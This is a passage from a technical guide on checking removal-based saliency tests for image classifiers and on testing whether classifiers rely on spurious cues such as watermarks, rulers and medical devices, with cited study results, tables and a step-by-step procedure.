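### Check 1: a random ranking of the same size and shape

Any removal test first needs a random control, and a single random ranking isn't enough. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) used 100 random pixel orders on CIFAR-10 and reported their mean score with a 95% interval. *AnswerMap* (2026) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about pictures. It deletes the region a map highlights, repeats the question, and measures how often the answer changes, compared with deleting a random region of the same size.

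The control should also match the map's shape, since one compact hole can do far more damage than scattered pixels. Shifting or rotating the map is an easy way to do this. Using another photograph's map also works, but is a stricter comparison because most maps cover the middle of the picture, where the object usually is.

The test fails this check when the map's score lies inside the random interval. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports such a case, with Grad-CAM deletion areas of 0.486 on a ResNet, against 0.498 for random pixels, and 0.544 on a DenseNet, against 0.508. Maps from Attention Rollout did far better, with 0.221 against 0.480. The paper concludes that the pixels Grad-CAM highlighted carried almost no useful signal, but the test may also have been insensitive on those two networks. Grad-CAM's score on the DenseNet varied between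 0.514 and 0.544 across training runs, so the small gap is weak evidence that it did worse than random pixels.

### Check 2: both removal orders

Running the test in both orders shows whether a map is good at the top of its ranking, the bottom, or both. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* found that methods ranked differently under the two orders and concluded that the orders measure different things.

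In a failure, a map clearly beats random in one order and not in the other. The breast-scan study by Poolpol and colleagues contains an example with attention masking, where the 95% intervals are in brackets:

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 (0.479 to 0.546) | 0.505 (0.471 to 0.539) |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 (0.394 to 0.430) | 0.525 (0.486 to 0.564) |
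| Grad-CAM | 0.336 (0.314 to 0.358) | 0.637 (0.605 to 0.669) |

Removing the patches that Grad-SAM ranks highest hurts the prediction, but restoring them to an empty scan helps little more than restoring random ones. The top-ranked patches seem to be necessary for the prediction but not sufficient. Reporting only the deletion test would therefore make Grad-SAM look better than it is.

Disagreement between the two orders doesn't prove that the test is broken. Agreement is also only limited evidence that it works, because both runs use the same fill and agreement can depend on the images. Even ROAD's two orders agreed on small photographs but not on larger ones.

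### Check 3: at least two unlike fills

Black and grey are two fills, but they tend to fail in the same way. A more useful pair combines a fill that certainly removes the content, such as a fixed colour or dropped tokens, with one that keeps the picture realistic, such as neighbour filling. The failure to look for is a conclusion that changes with the fill. For a single region, the results can be read like this:

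| Fixed colour | Realistic fill | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Drop | The model depends on the region |
| Drop | No drop | The colour disrupts the model, or the realistic fill restored the content |
| No drop | Drop | The colour is evidence for the class, or the realistic fill added evidence against it |
| No drop | No drop | The model doesn't need the region, or has a substitute elsewhere |

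The second row is the most common puzzle. If covering a random region of the same shape with the fixed colour causes a similar drop, the colour itself probably caused the original drop. If it doesn't, the tester should check the filled pictures for restored content.

The best first choice depends on the model and the size of the removed pieces. Blücher and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with heavy image augmentation kept recognising pictures with much of their area replaced by the mean colour, while the standard ResNet-50 didn't. They also found that simple colours disrupted the model less when the pieces were large. Neighbour and diffusion fills kept its confidence higher when the pieces were small, though part of that advantage probably comes from restoring the removed content.

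### Check 4: an out-of-distribution score

The tester should score the altered pictures at every removal level and compare their scores with those of ordinary pictures that the model didn't train on. The score should come from the model under test, for example the distance between a picture and its nearest training picture in the model's internal features.

An early rise in the score is one sign of failure, because it means that most of the area under the curve comes from pictures unlike the training data. The tester can then stop the test sooner or change the fill. A less obvious failure occurs when one map's holes make much stranger pictures than another's at the same removal level, which gives the first map an unfair advantage in a deletion test.

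FUD and other realistic fills can score well by restoring the removed content. Before accepting a fill, the tester therefore also needs to look at the filled pictures or measure how close the filled region is to the original.

### Check 5: a classifier that looks for filled pixels

Rong and colleagues trained a network with only three convolutional layers to spot filled pixels. The masks, which the tester already has, are all the labels such a detector needs for training.

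The test fails if the detector easily finds the filled pixels and a second classifier can predict the class from the masks alone. Together, these results mean mask leakage, which is a serious problem if the test retrains the model. Without retraining, they are mainly a warning that the fill leaves visible traces, which may affect the model.

A detector's failure to find anything is weaker evidence, because its three small layers cover only the immediate surroundings of each pixel. A larger network might still recognise a blurred or repeated patch.

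### Check 6: a model with known dependence

None of the other checks can show that a test ranks maps correctly, because nobody knows the right ranking for an ordinary network. Using a synthetic dataset doesn't fully solve this, because the network may not use every informative feature. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with informative objects in the middle and at the edges. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data while ignoring the objects in the middle.

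They therefore set the network's weights by hand. Its task is to name the most common colour among the patches in a picture. For each target colour (R, G, B), a detector calculates

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2),

where each I is 1 if that part of the pixel's colour matches the target and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 only when all three parts match. Later layers add up the matching pixels for each colour, so every coloured pixel matters, and equally so.

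A second version of the network imitates distribution shift. Extra detectors respond to any colour that isn't in the dataset, and random connections feed their output into the counting layers. A fill with an unfamiliar colour then disturbs the prediction unpredictably. The researchers ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched the pixels that mattered, and calculated the rank correlation with three standard tests:

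| Reaction to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N removes a fixed number of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of their scores. Sensitivity-N, insertion and deletion all got worse with the unpredictable reaction, and insertion had almost no correlation with the true ranking. Even without that reaction, the correlations for insertion and deletion were only moderate. This may be partly because a map ranks higher in the true ranking if it covers the right pixels, while insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels.

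A tester can run the planned test, with the planned fill, on a model like this. If the test scores maps known to be wrong above correct ones, it has failed. Even a small difference in fill can change the result. Integrated Gradients met the researchers' standard when its baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but not when it was black, (0, 0, 0), although the two look almost the same. Passing is only modest evidence because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. A partial substitute that takes less work is to add random errors to a good map in stages, as Zheng and colleagues did, and check whether the test ranks the versions in the right order.

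### What to report

Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat removal scores as complementary evidence, because they depend on the fill, the regions and the order. A reader can only judge that dependence if the write-up describes the test in enough detail. It should state:

- the model, whether its training included masked pictures, and which output the test records (probability or raw score, for the predicted or the correct class);
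- how the map became a ranking, including any smoothing, the treatment of negative scores and the handling of ties;
- the size of the removed pieces, the order, the step size and the stopping point;
- the exact values the model receives as fill after preprocessing, and the number of draws if the fill is random;
- whether the attribution method used the same fill as the test;
- the score and interval of the random control, and whether it matches the map's shape;
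- the results for every fill and both orders, including those that disagree;
- the out-of-distribution score along the curve, and the outcome on any model with known dependence.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* has a ten-item checklist for attribution studies that covers some of the same points and adds random seeds and known failure modes. It argues that dependence on a baseline is a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as independent of it. That is reasonable for a single explanation, but when comparing methods, a researcher could try ten fills and openly describe only the one that made their preferred method win. Choosing the fills before calculating any scores and reporting all of them guards against this.

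A usable result for the dog photograph might read like this, with invented numbers: "Replacing the top fifth of the patches with the mean colour lowered the probability of 'dog' from 0.95 to 0.40, while using shifted copies of the same mask lowered it to 0.80. With neighbour filling, the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.90."

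## Testing whether a model relies on a spurious cue

A tester who suspects that a classifier relies on the watermark needs to find out whether that mark changes the classifier's answer. This question is narrower than which saliency map is best, and the tester can't answer it from a map that highlights the corner where the watermark sits.

### Maps highlight the watermark whatever the model learned

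In February 2026 Clark and colleagues tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top of the picture. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, and in the last version none did. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

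The table gives the AUROC in per cent, which here is the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The top row shows that the confounded networks used the watermark. Their AUROC fell by 13 points when the watermark no longer predicted the class, but by only 6 when it was absent from every picture. Its absence lowers the "dog" score of every picture, and a shift that all pictures share doesn't change their order. In the balanced data, half of the cats carry the watermark and half of the dogs lack it, so many marked cats score above unmarked dogs. A tester who only removed watermarks and measured AUROC would miss more than half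 of the effect.

The researchers made maps with five attribution methods and divided the average importance inside the watermark area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 for pictures without the watermark and about 2 for the same pictures with it, whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced data. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in this ratio, while the choice of training data explained at most 3%.

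The 3% figure excludes the networks trained without watermarks. With those included, the training data explained between 8% and 31% of the variance, but this doesn't help a tester, because the watermark's measured importance was highest in the networks trained without it.

A plain edge detector, which uses no network, also highlighted the watermark. The researchers then reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values. The networks performed about as well as before, but for three of the five methods the watermark now mostly lowered the importance assigned to its area instead of raising it. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how much a structure stands out in the picture.

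A map that highlights the watermark can still be right about the network, because a network can depend on a mark that carries no information about the class. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, so the mark evidently affected their predictions, and a balanced network may use the mark's pixels to work out what lies beneath it. The maps could be partly right about dependence and still not help find spurious cues, because they look much the same whether the mark is evidence for "dog" or only a nuisance.

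The same ambiguity arises with skin photographs, where an explanation may highlight a ruler because of its sharp edges or because the classifier relies on it. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that a version of Grad-CAM consistently highlights a ruler in the corner of the picture, and attributes this to the edges. It also cites earlier work in which classifiers stayed accurate after researchers had removed the lesion, which suggests that the classifiers used rulers, ink or hair.

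### Cues the user doesn't know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) raised doubts about using maps for this purpose in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three cues in training pictures: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each appeared in only one class. The tasks used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

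To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they took pictures without the cue that the network had assigned to another class, and added the cue to them. The spurious score is the share of these pictures that the network then assigned to the cue's class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. This is an insertion test for a single cue and needs no saliency map.

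The maps marked a visible tag whether or not the network relied on it. For normal networks on the hand X-rays, the map's similarity to an ideal map of the tag ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, on a scale where two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. None of the map methods reliably revealed a dependence on the blurred background.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with saliency maps, even when participants had been told about possible cues. The median fell to 2 only among participants who knew about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names beforehand.

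### When a realistic fill exposes the cue

Once the tester has named the cue, a removal test can measure its effect directly. An in-distribution fill works best for a small, local mark that the surrounding pixels don't predict. The watermark on the dog photograph is close to ideal for neighbour filling:

1. Draw a mask that covers every pixel the watermark has altered, plus a small margin.
2. Fill the masked area from the pixels around it.
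3. Look at the result and check that no letters are legible.
4. Run both pictures through the classifier and record the change in "dog".
5. Move the same mask to the opposite corner of the original picture, and repeat.

Suppose an in-distribution fill lowers the probability by 0.38 (from 0.95 to 0.57) when it covers the watermark, and by 0.02 (from 0.95 to 0.93) when it covers the opposite corner. About 0.36 of the drop then comes from the watermark itself. With black fill, the drops might be 0.45 and 0.15. The difference of 0.30 measures the watermark's effect only if the black rectangle itself lowers the probability equally in both corners. The result depends less on that assumption when the drop in the opposite corner is smaller.

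*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes such a test for the text printed on chest X-rays. A network trained on the original pictures became significantly worse at recognising the projection (the direction from which the X-ray was taken) when the researchers removed the text. Networks trained on pictures without text did well whether the researchers inpainted the text or covered it with boxes. The inpainting or boxes alone are therefore less likely to have caused the first network's errors, although the comparison networks may have become used to such changes during training.

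If filling in part of an image changes a network's output, that doesn't prove the network learned a spurious correlation. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) studies the dark corners that some cameras leave around a skin photograph. On pictures with large dark corners, the network classified nearly everything as melanoma and recognised only 1% of the harmless lesions as harmless. Filling the corners with Telea's neighbour-based algorithm raised this to 50%. The network depended heavily on the corners, but it can't have learned to associate them with melanoma, because its training pictures had none. A more likely explanation is that melanomas are often dark, so the network treated the dark corners as signs of melanoma.

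Some marks overlap the evidence a model should use. *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (2023) explains that the text and calipers (marks an operator places to measure something) in these images are typically inside the clinically important part of the picture. Filling them in also replaces some anatomy, so the control mask needs to cover similar anatomy. An empty corner would be too easy a comparison because filling it in replaces no anatomy.

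### Snow in place of snow

When a spurious cue is in the background, a realistic fill can hide the model's reliance on it. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. Suppose the classifier recognises a husky only because of the snow. If a generative model replaces the snow, it paints more snow, so the evidence stays in the picture. If it replaces the dog, it also paints snow, so the evidence grows. Picard and colleagues conclude that such a fill is suitable only when the model doesn't rely on the background, but the tester is trying to find out whether it does.

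A simple model shows how much sensitivity the test loses. Its "husky" score is the share of the picture that is snow, and the photograph is 60% snow and 40% dog.

| Fill | Score after removing the snow | Score after removing the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.60 → 0 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Inpainted snow | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 1.00 |

With inpainting, removing the only cue the model uses has no effect. A full deletion test still distinguishes the faithful map, which ranks the snow first, from one that ranks the dog first. With black fill, the area under the curve is 0.18 for the snow-first map and 0.42 for the dog-first map. With inpainted snow, the areas are 0.68 and 0.92. The gap is still 0.24 because the score now rises sooner with the dog-first map. Inpainting is therefore a bigger problem when testing one region than when comparing two maps. In a real classifier, though, a probability that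 starts at 0.95 has little room to rise, so most of the gap would disappear.

The second column also suggests a better test. If the model still answers "husky" after the dog is removed, the rest of the picture must be enough to produce that answer. The tester can also choose the background instead of leaving it to the generator. Replacing the snow with grass would show whether the model relies on the snow, even though the training data may contain few huskies on grass.

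### Cues that the rest of the picture predicts

An inpainter can restore a local mark too, if the remaining picture predicts it. In the earlier watermark example, a perfect inpainter put the watermark back in 80% of the fills, and the drop was 0.08 instead of 0.40. A tester can measure this problem by running a watermark detector on the filled pictures. If the detector finds the watermark in a share r of them, and a restored watermark has the same effect as the original, then

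full effect = observed drop / (1 − r).

Here that is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.40. It is simpler to discard the fills in which the watermark returns and average the rest. Neither remedy works well when r is close to 1. At r = 0.99, the observed drop would be 0.004, which ordinary noise could easily hide, and only about 1% of the fills would be left to average.

*PRISM* (2025) used a text-guided diffusion model to remove medical devices from chest X-rays. A classifier trained on the original data still detected devices in the edited X-rays, probably because devices often accompany fluid around the lungs, which the edits left in place. If a classifier can infer a missing device from signs of disease, a generative model trained on similar images may also be able to infer the device and may redraw it.

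Generative models can also remove too much. If removing a disease also removes the tube that doctors use to treat it, a classifier that relies on the tube will correctly answer "no disease" and appear to pass the test.

### Noise instead of removal

Adding noise to the snow disturbs it without painting new snow. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, used noise in a large search for spurious cues in ImageNet. For each of 232 classes, they took the five internal features of a network that contributed most to predicting that class. Crowd workers looked at the pictures that activated each feature most and judged whether the feature belonged to the object, a separate object or the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, across 93 classes.

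Singla and Feizi then tested an ordinary ResNet-50. For a picture x and a mask m with values between 0 and 1, they computed

x + σ(z ⊙ m),

where z is random noise, σ sets its strength and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Strongly masked pixels receive the most noise. They chose this over black fill to limit distribution shift, and because their masks covered the features only roughly.

The most striking result was for "drake", a male duck, where the network classified 95.4% of the pictures correctly. Adding noise to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, some spurious feature caused a drop at least 20% larger than some core feature did.

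The noise was weak enough to leave the contents recognisable, so the experiment measures how fragile the prediction is to noise in a region, which can differ from the effect of removing the region. Noise is probably more disruptive on smooth water than on a finely patterned head, and it may resemble some other texture. Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they made the average size of the noise similar across features, which rules out unequal amounts of noise as the explanation but not unequal sensitivity to it. The gap for "drake" is large enough to make reliance on the surroundings a good hypothesis, and replacing the water with dry land would test it more directly.

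### Duplicated cues and missing cues

Cues often come in groups. A skin photograph may contain both a ruler and ink, and Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, raise the possibility that pacemakers and text markers occur together on X-rays. Suppose a picture contains two such marks, and compare a network that needs either one with a network that needs both:

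| Network's rule | Effect of removing one mark from a picture with both | Effect of adding one mark to a picture with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Either mark is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both marks are necessary | 1 | 0 |

A tester needs both removal and insertion, because removal misses the first kind of dependence and insertion misses the second. Removing the two marks together would also expose the first kind, but only if the tester knows about both marks.

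Sometimes a model makes a mistake because a spurious cue is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often classified sheep as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which gives no hint that the missing square was the cause. A removal test would do no better, because there is no square to remove and filling the corner of a meadow from the surrounding pixels would only produce more meadow.

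Bacha and George found the cause in the training data. For each training picture, they computed how its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, would change with each of the network's parameters. They compared this list with the same list for the test picture by taking the cosine of the angle between the two. A high cosine means that a training step on one picture would also reduce the loss on the other. The most influential training pictures were sheep with red squares. They then computed which pixels in those pictures the cosine was most sensitive to, and the resulting map highlighted the square.

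In a separate check on CIFAR-10, they kept only the top 20% of a training picture's pixels according to such a map and trained the network for one more step on the result. This lowered the loss on the test picture by 0.08 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. The maps therefore carry information about what the network learns from a picture.

The sheep experiment is an easy case because the researchers deliberately put the square on the sheep pictures, so they knew what to look for. The method is most useful for suggesting a cue that a tester hasn't thought of. An insertion test can then confirm that the model relies on that cue. If adding a red square to the misclassified sheep pictures changes the answer to "sheep", and adding a blue square doesn't, the missing red square caused the error.

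### Pacemakers, chest drains and skin markings

Medical researchers have run some of the most careful tests of this kind, because treatment often leaves marks that predict the disease. They usually call such a cue a shortcut. *RoentMod* groups the methods for finding shortcuts into heatmaps, "shortcut testing" and counterfactual image editing, which changes an image to show how it would look with or without the cue.

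Weng and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove and add cues. To remove a pacemaker, for example, a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker" at each denoising step, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. Later steps allow changes only where the image already differs noticeably from the original. Unlike FUD's class term, the steering targets the cue rather than the diagnosis under test. The steering classifier could still learn to use the disease as a hint that the cue is present, so for the medical datasets they trained it only on patients with the disease.

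They then trained networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased cases had the cue. At 50%, the cue carried no information. The table shows the average change and the average absolute change in the network's confidence in the disease.

| Disease and cue | Diseased cases with cue | Cue removed | Cue added | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.36 |
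| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 100% | −0.15 | +0.20 | 0.19 |
| | 50% | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

Removing the pacemaker clearly reveals the first network's dependence. Removing the chest drain barely reveals any, although every diseased case in that network's training data had a drain. Adding a drain has more than five times the effect of removing one. The paper doesn't explain this difference. The diffusion model may have left traces of the drain, a long, thin tube, or other signs of treatment may have taken its place.

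The last column shows why a comparison network is useful. Editing the pacemaker produced a change of 0.12 even in the network for which pacemakers were uninformative. This change is probably mostly a side effect of the editing, but on its own it could be mistaken for moderate reliance. The signed averages of 0.01 and 0.02 fit the side-effect explanation, because side effects in opposite directions cancel out.

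In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) reverse the test by removing the disease (a collapsed lung) and keeping the cue (a drain). Only 1% of the pictures in their collapsed-lung dataset had a drain but no collapsed lung, which left 16 real test pictures. Editing added 628 more. A previous editing method, guided by text alone, could remove the drain along with the disease. RadEdit therefore uses one mask for the area that should change and another for the area that must not. The diffusion model can adjust everything else slightly to avoid seams.

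They did the same for COVID-19, using a dataset in which all positive cases came from one source and all negative cases from another. These are the accuracies, where the right answer for every edited picture is "no disease":

| Network | Real test pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, biased training data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, comparison network | 93.7% | 81.7% |
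| COVID-19, biased training data | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, comparison network | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The comparison networks are the best evidence that the edits worked. If the edited pictures still contained the disease, or looked very strange, those networks should have failed too. For the collapsed lung, the comparison network had trained on a different dataset and had learned to outline the drain and the collapsed area, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the link between drains and disease. But a fall from 93% to 18% is hard to explain without that link.

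The main advantage of removing the disease is that the cue doesn't have to be masked. In the COVID-19 test, the cue was any difference between the two sources, such as letter markers or the field of view, and no mask could cover all of these. The disadvantage is that the result can't be used to tell which of these differences the network relied on.

Skin markings allow simpler tests. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* examines coloured patches that appear only beside benign lesions in its dataset. When the researchers inpainted the patches, the network recognised fewer of these lesions as benign, but it still got many right. It also did much better on the inpainted images than on images that had never contained a patch, so the patches may have been more common in easy cases. If so, comparing different images with and without patches would exaggerate the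 patch's effect, which is a good reason to compare each image with its own edited copy. The researchers also added patches to images of malignant lesions. They consider this case more serious and call the bias it revealed potentially dangerous, since a patch could lead the network to miss a cancer.

The cleanest comparison uses real photographs of the same subject with and without the cue, so nothing has to be filled in. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) uses a test set with two photographs of each of 130 lesions (23 of them malignant), one with surgical markings and one without. No comparable set with rulers was publicly available, so the researchers pasted rulers onto the unmarked photographs. An earlier study had found no statistically significant difference between the effects of pasted and real rulers.

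### The procedure

These studies suggest a procedure in six steps.

1. **Name the cue.** "The watermark in the upper corner" is testable, but "the background" isn't until the tester says which property of it matters. Saliency maps, influential training pictures and knowledge of how people collected the data can all suggest candidates.
2. **Decide what its absence looks like.** For a watermark, this is the same corner without a mark. For snow, it has to be some other ground, such as grass. For a cue like the red square, absence is the normal state, and the test has to start with insertion.
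3. **Fill the region.** Neighbour filling suits small marks on simple backgrounds. A generative model suits marks on top of detailed content, as long as a detector or a person confirms that the mark is gone. A real photograph without the cue is better than either.
4. **Compare with a matched control region.** Use the same mask shape and the same fill, on similar content in the same picture.
5. **Insert the cue elsewhere.** Add it to pictures of another class that lack it. As a control, add a different mark that is equally large and visible.
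6. **Repeat on networks trained with and without the association.** One network should have met the cue mostly on one class, and the other equally often on every class.

The comparison network in the last step should be trained on data in which the cue is balanced across classes, so that the cue is familiar but doesn't help predict the class. A network trained without the cue is a poor comparison because an unfamiliar mark can change a prediction simply by being unfamiliar. Clark and colleagues' networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, and the skin network trained without dark corners classified nearly all images with dark corners as melanoma.

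With invented numbers, the average changes in the probability of "dog" might look like this:

| Edit | Suspect network | Balanced network |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the watermark in dog pictures | −0.38 | −0.03 |
| Fill the opposite corner in the same pictures | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Add the watermark to cat pictures | +0.30 | +0.03 |
| Add a different logo to the same cat pictures | +0.04 | +0.02 |

After the effects of the control edits are subtracted, removing the watermark has an effect of 0.36 on the suspect network and 0.01 on the balanced one. Inserting it has effects of 0.26 and 0.01. The suspect network relies on this watermark in particular, and neither the fill nor the strangeness of logos in general explains the result.

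Someone who can't train a balanced network can still do the first five steps. The result shows whether the cue changes the output, but not whether the network learned the cue as evidence for the class.

### Reading the outcomes

Here an effect means a change clearly larger than the change from the matched control edit.

| Removal | Insertion | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The network relies on the cue |
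| Effect | No effect | The cue counts only together with other content, or the inserted copy is unconvincing |
| No effect | Effect | The network can use the cue, but the fill restored it or something else in the picture replaces it |
| No effect | No effect | The test found no reliance on this cue in these pictures |
| Effect in both networks | Effect in both networks | The edit or the mark's appearance disturbs networks in general |

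Testers are more likely to read too much into the fourth row than into any other. It doesn't rule out that the network relies on other cues, or on the same cue in other kinds of pictures. If two marks are both necessary and the test pictures contain only one of them, neither edit will have any effect.

Measuring only the change in probability can also hide an effect. Suppose a two-class network's score for "dog" exceeds its score for "cat" by 10, and the watermark contributes 4 of those points. Removing the watermark lowers the difference to 6, but the probability of "dog" only falls from 0.99995 to 0.998. Recording the raw class scores as well avoids this problem.

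A tester can check whether a null result is informative by running the same edits on a network known to rely on the cue, such as one trained with the watermark on every dog and no cat. If the test finds no reliance in that network, it couldn't have found any in the suspect network. A test can easily miss reliance in this way. When Weng and colleagues removed chest drains from images, the confidence of their most biased network changed by only 0.04.
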